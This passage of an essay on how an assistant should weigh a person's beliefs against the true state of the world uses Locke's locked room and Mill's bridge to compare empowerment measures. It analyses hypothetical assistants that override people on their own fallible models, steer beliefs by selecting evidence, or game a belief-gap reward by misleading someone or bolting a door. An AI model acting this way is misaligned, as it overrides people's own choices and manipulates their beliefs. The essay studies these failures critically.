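So far the assistant and the person have disagreed about the values of variables that both their models include, such as the position of the switch, but their models may not include the same variables. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that what people value depends on variables in their own models of the world, and that these variables need not correspond to anything in an AI's model or in reality.

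A person might turn the thermostat up to 30 degrees to warm the house faster because they think the dial controls how hard the boiler works. If the assistant's model has only a target temperature and a boiler that is either on or off, it has no variable for how hard the boiler works, so it can't represent the person's belief.

Lang and Forré (2025) study a version of this problem in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, where the aim is to learn people's values from their ratings of an AI's behavior, even when people misjudge what it did. In a well-known case, people watching a video gave a robot hand good ratings for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If the AI knows what they thought they saw, it can credit the rating to grasping. Lang and Forré infer values from known beliefs, while inverse planning with known goals infers beliefs, so each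 method assumes what the other infers.

They describe an event by features, each present to some degree. A person's rating is

rating = Σ (how strongly they believe each feature is present) × (how much they value it)

Suppose someone rating videos of the lamp panel wrongly believes that the two lamps always light together, and gives a 5 whenever they think the lamps are on. Values of 5 and 0 for the two lamps fit these ratings, but so do 0 and 5, or 2 and 3. If the AI later lights only the left lamp, it can't tell how much the person values that. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if people's beliefs across all the videos vary enough that weighted sums of them can reproduce every combination of features that can really occur.

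They also prove that the AI can use its own features instead of the person's if each of the person's features is a fixed weighted sum of the AI's, both in what really happens and in what the person believes happened, and if the AI's model is free of the ambiguity just described. For example, if "cosy" means a certain mixture of warmth and humidity, the AI can track warmth and humidity instead. They suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might supply suitable features, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test this. The framework also assumes that every feature has a true strength in each course of events, even if the person can't work it out, but "how hard the boiler is working", as the person at the thermostat imagines it, has no true strength.

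Sometimes the assistant can avoid translating by comparing predictions about things that both parties can observe. The person expects the room to be warm after half an hour if they set the dial to 30 and still cool if they set it to 20, but it will actually be equally cool either way. Subjective empowerment over the room's temperature at that time is 1 bit and objective empowerment is 0, and neither calculation involves the boiler. But to explain the mistake, the assistant would have to know what the person thinks is happening inside the boiler.

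### The privacy cost of a good belief model

Better inference requires more information about the person. *Assisted Perception* asked people for their goal after every round, and *BASIS* scores rose with longer conversation histories. A detailed model of a person would record what they don't know, which mistakes they keep making and how easily they change their mind. Employers, insurers and fraudsters could all be interested in such a record.

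Whoever runs the assistant could also misuse the model. Assistive state estimation predicts what a person would believe after each possible observation, then shows them the observation that would bring their belief closest to the assistant's. Anyone who replaced the assistant's belief with a false one could use the same program to mislead the person, and a more accurate model of the person would make this more effective.

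None of these studies measures the loss of privacy, but some of their methods suggest ways to reduce it. A model pooled over many people, as in the navigation task, doesn't require a lasting profile of anyone, although it will miss mistakes that only one person makes. An assistant could also keep only the beliefs that matter for the task at hand, store them on the person's own device and delete them afterwards. For the lamp panel, one question about the left button would often be enough, and the assistant could delete the answer once the right lamp was on.

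## Should the person's model or the true one count?

An assistant that knew exactly what a person believed would still have to decide how much those beliefs should count. Philosophers writing about liberty have long argued over similar cases, and two of their examples are good tests of the measures.

### A locked room and an unsafe bridge

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke imagines that someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in with a person he has been longing to see. The man wakes, is delighted with the company and stays. Locke says that he stays voluntarily but is "not at liberty not to stay", because Locke defines liberty as the power to do something or not do it, whichever one's mind prefers. Suppose the man hasn't tried the door and thinks it is unlocked. In the reverse case, a man sits in an unlocked room and is sure that the door is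 locked.

The other example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A traveller is about to step onto a bridge that is known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks a passer-by may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the traveller "does not desire to fall into the river".

The table shows the score in bits for one move in each case. The goals are to be inside or outside the room, and on the near or far bank. The man who thinks the door is locked doesn't try it.

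| Situation | Subjective empowerment | Objective empowerment | Effective power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door is locked, but he thinks it is open | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The door is open, but he thinks it is locked | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The bridge will collapse, but he thinks it is sound | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The traveller has a full bit of objective empowerment because landing in the river is a different outcome from staying on the bank. Effective power is zero in every case because each man can attain exactly one goal, staying where he is.

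### Arguments for the person's model

One argument starts from what options are for:

1. Options matter because people can choose between them.
2. Nobody can choose an option they don't believe they have.
3. So an option that a person doesn't know about adds nothing to their power.

Locke's account of the will supports the second premise. He describes willing as the mind exerting the control "it takes itself to have" over the body. *Locke On Freedom*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concludes that someone who doesn't believe they can fly cannot will to fly, however much they would like to. Likewise, the man in the open room can't will to leave.

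But he can choose to try the handle, and then he would be out. So the conclusion doesn't follow for options that a person could stumble on by doing something they already know how to do. A defender of the argument can rightly answer that a man who is certain the door is locked has no reason to try it, but this makes his power depend on how sure he is. If he wanted to leave and thought there was even a 1% chance the door was unlocked, he would try it, since trying takes almost no effort.

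In *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty*, Garnett (2007) considers a simple definition of liberty, that a person is at liberty to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. His example is a prisoner whose cell has a seven-digit combination lock. Like the robber at the safe, the prisoner can press the right digits but doesn't know them, so he would fail if he tried to open the door. Garnett concludes that ignorance can limit liberty whether or not someone else caused it.

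Under the same definition, the man in the open room is free to leave, because the door would open if he tried it. The definition therefore counts not knowing how to do something as a limit, but not mistakenly believing that it can't be done. Effective power counts both as limits, because it predicts whether the person will try rather than assuming they will.

Garnett treats ignorance as a limit on people's options mainly because he thinks options can't be counted otherwise. The philosopher Onora O'Neill had objected that any list of liberties can be made as long as any other by describing its items in more detail. The liberty to raise an arm, for example, divides into liberties to raise it by 20 centimetres, by 19.9 and so on without end. Garnett replies that nobody can control an arm down to the last particle, so the list should stop at the most specific actions the person can perform. Redescribing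 an action doesn't lengthen the list either. A footballer might happen to score at the moment an asteroid hits Alpha Centauri, but he doesn't know how to time a shot to the impact, so doing that isn't one of his liberties.

Channel capacity already accounts for limits on a person's control. If the lamps on the panel glow in four random shades, a person who can't choose the shade still has 1 bit. But objective empowerment doesn't account for ignorance. For one attempt at the cell door, it gives the prisoner, who doesn't know the code, the same 1 bit as someone who does.

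The other argument for the person's model is political:

1. An assistant that scores people by a model they don't share will tend to act on that model.
2. Acting on it against their judgement about their own affairs is paternalism.
3. Paternalism towards competent adults is wrong.

Mill's traveller is awkward for this argument, since Mill opposed paternalism and still allowed the passer-by to seize him. But Mill allowed this only if there is no time for a warning and the fall is certain. If there is only a danger, nobody but the traveller can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, and he should be "only warned". Mill made exceptions to this rule for children and for people who are delirious or too absorbed to think.

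Joel Feinberg generalized this idea. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he held that preventing people from harming themselves is a good reason for a law if and only if their choice is less than substantially voluntary. On his view, the state may require motorcyclists to take a safety course but must then let them decide whether to wear helmets.

Jason Hanna attacks this distinction in *In Our Best Interest* (2018). According to Andrew Cohen's review, Hanna argues that the compulsory course either serves the riders' interests against their wishes, in which case paternalism is sometimes fine, or wrongly restricts their freedom to choose on their own terms. Cohen finds most of the book convincing but thinks it overlooks people who would rather be free to fail than have somebody manage their choices. These people don't want to fail, but they object to others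 deciding for them, even when the others are right.

Cohen's reply is a good reason not to rope off the bridge against an informed traveller's will. It is a much weaker reason to ignore the state of the bridge, because a traveller can't decide to take a risk he has never heard of. The political argument is weak in its first premise, because an assistant can use its own model to notice the danger and then only mention it.

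Using the person's model also doesn't prevent paternalism. Heitzig and Potham expect that an assistant maximising long-term power would give people the means to harm themselves only if it thought they would most probably not do so. It would do this even if the people agreed with it about every fact.

### Arguments for the true model

The case for the true model can also be put in three steps:

1. Believing in an option doesn't create it.
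2. Ignorance can be cured, while a destroyed option may be lost for good.
3. So an assistant should protect what is really possible and treat ignorance as a temporary obstacle.

Locke's locked room makes the first premise hard to deny. One could deny it by saying that the man lacks nothing as long as he wants to stay. *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011) attributes a similar view to Thomas Hobbes, for whom freedom requires only that the option you prefer be available, and contrasts it with Isaiah Berlin's view that every option must be available. The problem with the Hobbesian view is that the man would become unfree as soon as he wanted to leave, although nothing about the door had changed.

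Some philosophers go further and leave the person's knowledge out altogether. Garnett (2022) describes the view of Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer that a person's freedom depends on the range of bodily movements that nothing physically prevents. This is the closest view in political philosophy to objective empowerment. It gives the intuitive answer about the two rooms, that only the first man is a prisoner.

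The combination lock is a harder case. Garnett points out in his 2007 paper that pressing the right seven digits is the same act as opening the lock. If the two are one liberty, as Carter's theory implies, then either the prisoner is free to leave or he isn't free to press those digits, and neither seems right.

A defender of the true model can reply that the prisoner is able to learn the code by trying every possibility. But there are ten million codes, and at ten seconds each he would need about 19 months on average, while an assistant that knew the code could tell him in one sentence. A score that ignores how hard it is to find out will treat a person who is about to learn the code the same as one who probably never will.

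Philosophers also disagree about whether ignorance is a question of liberty at all. According to Garnett, Stanley Benn argued that to call someone unfree is to demand a justification, which makes sense only if another person could have acted differently. Garnett replies that this is only one use of the concept. The dispute may matter less than it seems for an assistant, because most of Benn's allies accept that ignorance limits freedom when someone else is responsible for it. An assistant that knows the door is open and says nothing is at least partly responsible for the man's staying.

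### The argument for combining them

The third position is that power is what a person would bring about by acting as they do. Their actions depend on their beliefs, and the results depend on how the world responds, so both the person's model and the true one count, as they do in effective power.

This seems to me the most convincing account of the power people have at the moment, but it gives all three men a score of zero, although they need different things. The man in the locked room needs a key, the man in the open room needs to be told about the door, and the traveller needs a warning. To tell these cases apart, we can recalculate the score as if each man knew the truth. It then rises to 1 bit in the open room but stays at zero in the locked one. It also stays at zero for the traveller, unless he can reach a sound bridge upstream. The main reason to warn him is that if he drowns, he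 can't attain any later goals, which a one-move calculation leaves out.

Help from other people raises a subtler problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on Locke describes a person whose arm is chained down, while a bystander stands ready to break the chains as soon as the person wills the arm to rise. The entry denies that the person is free to raise the arm, even though it would rise if they willed it. Effective power would give full credit here, as it does to someone who can light the lamp only by asking the assistant. *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* argues that a person is free only if the doors are open and no powerful doorkeeper could close them. By this standard, an assistant is a doorkeeper even if it opens every door on request. One could calculate the score a second time for an unhelpful assistant, as Oberman does for harmful advice.

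### The assistant's model is not the truth

Mill could stipulate that the bridge was unsafe, but an assistant has to rely on an inspection report, a camera image or a pattern in its training data. In practice, then, the choice is usually between two fallible models, the person's and the assistant's.

Suppose that the assistant is right about bridges 90% of the time and the traveller 80% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the only question is whether this bridge is safe. When they disagree, one of them must be right and the other wrong. The chance that it is the assistant who is right is

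(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

So an assistant that is wrong one time in ten overall is wrong in nearly a third of its disagreements with this traveller. If the traveller is an engineer who is right 95% of the time, that share rises to about two thirds. An assistant that treats its own model as the truth will therefore make most of its mistakes with the people who know most about the subject. If it stops the engineer who repaired the bridge this morning from crossing, it will also wrongly record that it saved a life.

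Sometimes neither side can show that the other is wrong. Two surveyors might look at the same cracks and put the chance of collapse at 2% and 30%. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that a person and an AI system with the same tastes may still choose differently if their beliefs about the world differ. It treats this as an open problem for assistants that learn people's tastes but form their own beliefs. There is then no agreed set of effects from which to compute objective empowerment, and a single figure would hide the disagreement. Even if the surveyors agreed on 10%, Mill would still leave it to the traveller to decide whether the errand was worth the risk.

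The balance changes when the assistant knows much more than the traveller. If it were right 99% of the time and he were right 80% of the time, it would be right in 96% of their disagreements. But he would have little chance of checking what it told him. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) models a person who asks a superintelligent system a question, receives an answer with supporting evidence, and then picks whichever answer now seems most probable. The person makes the final choice, but the system has helped to form the beliefs behind it by choosing the evidence.

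Such an assistant may also be unable to pass on some of what it knows. Heitzig and Potham mention an assistant that does research and shares its findings, some of which only it can understand. Sharing those would increase its power more than the person's. A score based on what the person can do with the findings would at least not count such sharing as help.

### Three ways to settle a disagreement

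The simplest procedure is to tell the person and measure again. Mill's warning works like this, and so does his proposal to label poisons. He argued that "the buyer cannot wish not to know" that a substance is poisonous, but he objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, since that would make legitimate purchases expensive and sometimes impossible.

Most people seem to share this preference for information. In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) let members of the American public intervene when somebody was about to choose against their own preferences because they misunderstood the options. The study had 14,000 participants. According to a column from NHH, the Norwegian School of Economics, some people favoured a gamble over a guaranteed payment because they misunderstood the odds. A large majority of the onlookers were willing to correct the mistake,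 while only a minority removed the option. The onlookers knew the real odds, so the study doesn't show what people would want from an adviser who might be wrong.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support human agency, also counts correcting a misinformed user as support. In one part of the test, a simulated user sends a dense paragraph containing one false statement, without asking for anything, and the assistant has to point out the error. As in the experiment on gambles, someone has decided in advance which statement is false.

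An assistant without that advantage should show its evidence as well as its conclusion. The engineer can then reply that the inspection report is a week old. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies systems that point out relevant facts to a decision-maker. It suggests that revealing facts without altering them may work reasonably well even when the two sides have different beliefs and don't fully trust each other, but leaves this as an extension to explore. Showing people evidence also takes time and may not convince them.

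When there is no time, a short interruption may be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism discusses a traveller who speaks only Japanese and can't understand the warning. A soft paternalist would stop him by force, but only to find out whether he knows about the danger. This delays an informed traveller by only a few minutes, so it is easier to justify on uncertain evidence than closing the bridge.

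A second procedure is to score each action under both models and act only if neither score falls. For the two rooms this works fairly well. The assistant may unlock the locked door, since objective empowerment rises and subjective empowerment stays at 1 bit. It may not bolt the open door, even though the man inside would never notice. (A stricter rule that required both scores to rise would leave the first man locked in, because he already thinks he can leave.)

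The rule would wrongly forbid holding the traveller back at the bridge. Doing so lowers both scores from 1 bit to zero, because he can no longer reach the far bank in his model or the river in the assistant's. The rule would also forbid telling the man in the locked room that he is locked in, or telling someone that their panel is dead. Requiring agreement is a sensible check before an assistant does something irreversible, but the rule should not apply to giving honest information, and it needs an exception for emergencies like Mill's.

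The third procedure is to let the person decide. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training AI models from a written specification, includes the instruction to point out risks a person may not have considered and then respect their choice. This combines well with telling people first, and it lets the person judge how much their own errand matters. It doesn't help with options the person has never thought of until somebody mentions them.

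Mill also set a limit on such choices. He would not enforce a contract by which people sold themselves into slavery, because he thought freedom gave nobody a right to be "free not to be free". His exception covers giving up all future choice. An assistant that maximised options would wrongly extend it to any commitment that lowers its measure of them, such as marrying, emigrating or having children. People who make these commitments usually know that they are closing off options.

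### Options the person may discover later

Suppose a builder asks whether to brick up the door of the open room. The man inside is sure the door is locked, so his effective power today will be the same either way. But if there is a 5% chance each day that he leans on the handle by accident, bricking up the door would take away a 79% chance that he finds the way out within a month.

The best argument for preserving options that people don't know about is that their knowledge and preferences may change. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), a study of information and paternalism, makes this point and notes that we choose with the ones we have now. Heitzig and Potham's assistant has a similar reason to delay irreversible actions, since waiting leaves the decision to the person for longer.

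Still, there is no end to the options a person might one day discover, so nobody can preserve them all. Keeping one open can also prevent something the person wants now, such as a bookcase where the door is. A reasonable approach is to weight each unknown option by the chance that the person will learn of it in time to use it. The assistant can often make that chance close to certain by telling the person about the door, and it usually has time to do so if it has time to ask the builder to wait.

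### Reporting the gap

An assistant could also report both scores instead of choosing one. In the locked room, the man's score is 1 bit by his own model and 0 by the true one, so he would learn that he has fewer options than he thinks. In the open room, the scores are reversed, and he would learn that he has more. At the bridge, however, both scores are 1 bit, so the report would not show that anything was wrong.

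A comparison of the chances of reaching a particular goal is more useful:

| Situation and goal | Chance the person expects | Chance the assistant predicts | Chance it predicts once the person knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked room, getting out | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Open room, getting out | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unsafe bridge, reaching the far bank | 1 | 0 | 0, or 1 if there is a sound bridge upstream |

The first two figures differ for the locked room and the bridge, where the person is counting on something that won't happen. They agree for the open room, because the man expects to stay inside and will, so only the last column shows that he is missing an option. An assistant therefore needs to compare what will happen both with what the person expects and with what would happen if the person knew more.

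For most decisions, I think telling the person where the two models disagree is better than choosing one. A traveller can check and dispute "You expect the bridge to hold, and last week's inspection found that it won't", but not "Your effective power is zero". The first statement also allows for the assistant being wrong.

The gap would make a bad target, though. A reward for closing it, like the penalty Heitzig and Potham suggest for mismatched beliefs, could lead an assistant to talk the engineer out of a correct belief. The assistant could also close the gap by bolting the door of the open room. The man's belief would then be true, and his subjective and objective empowerment would both be zero.
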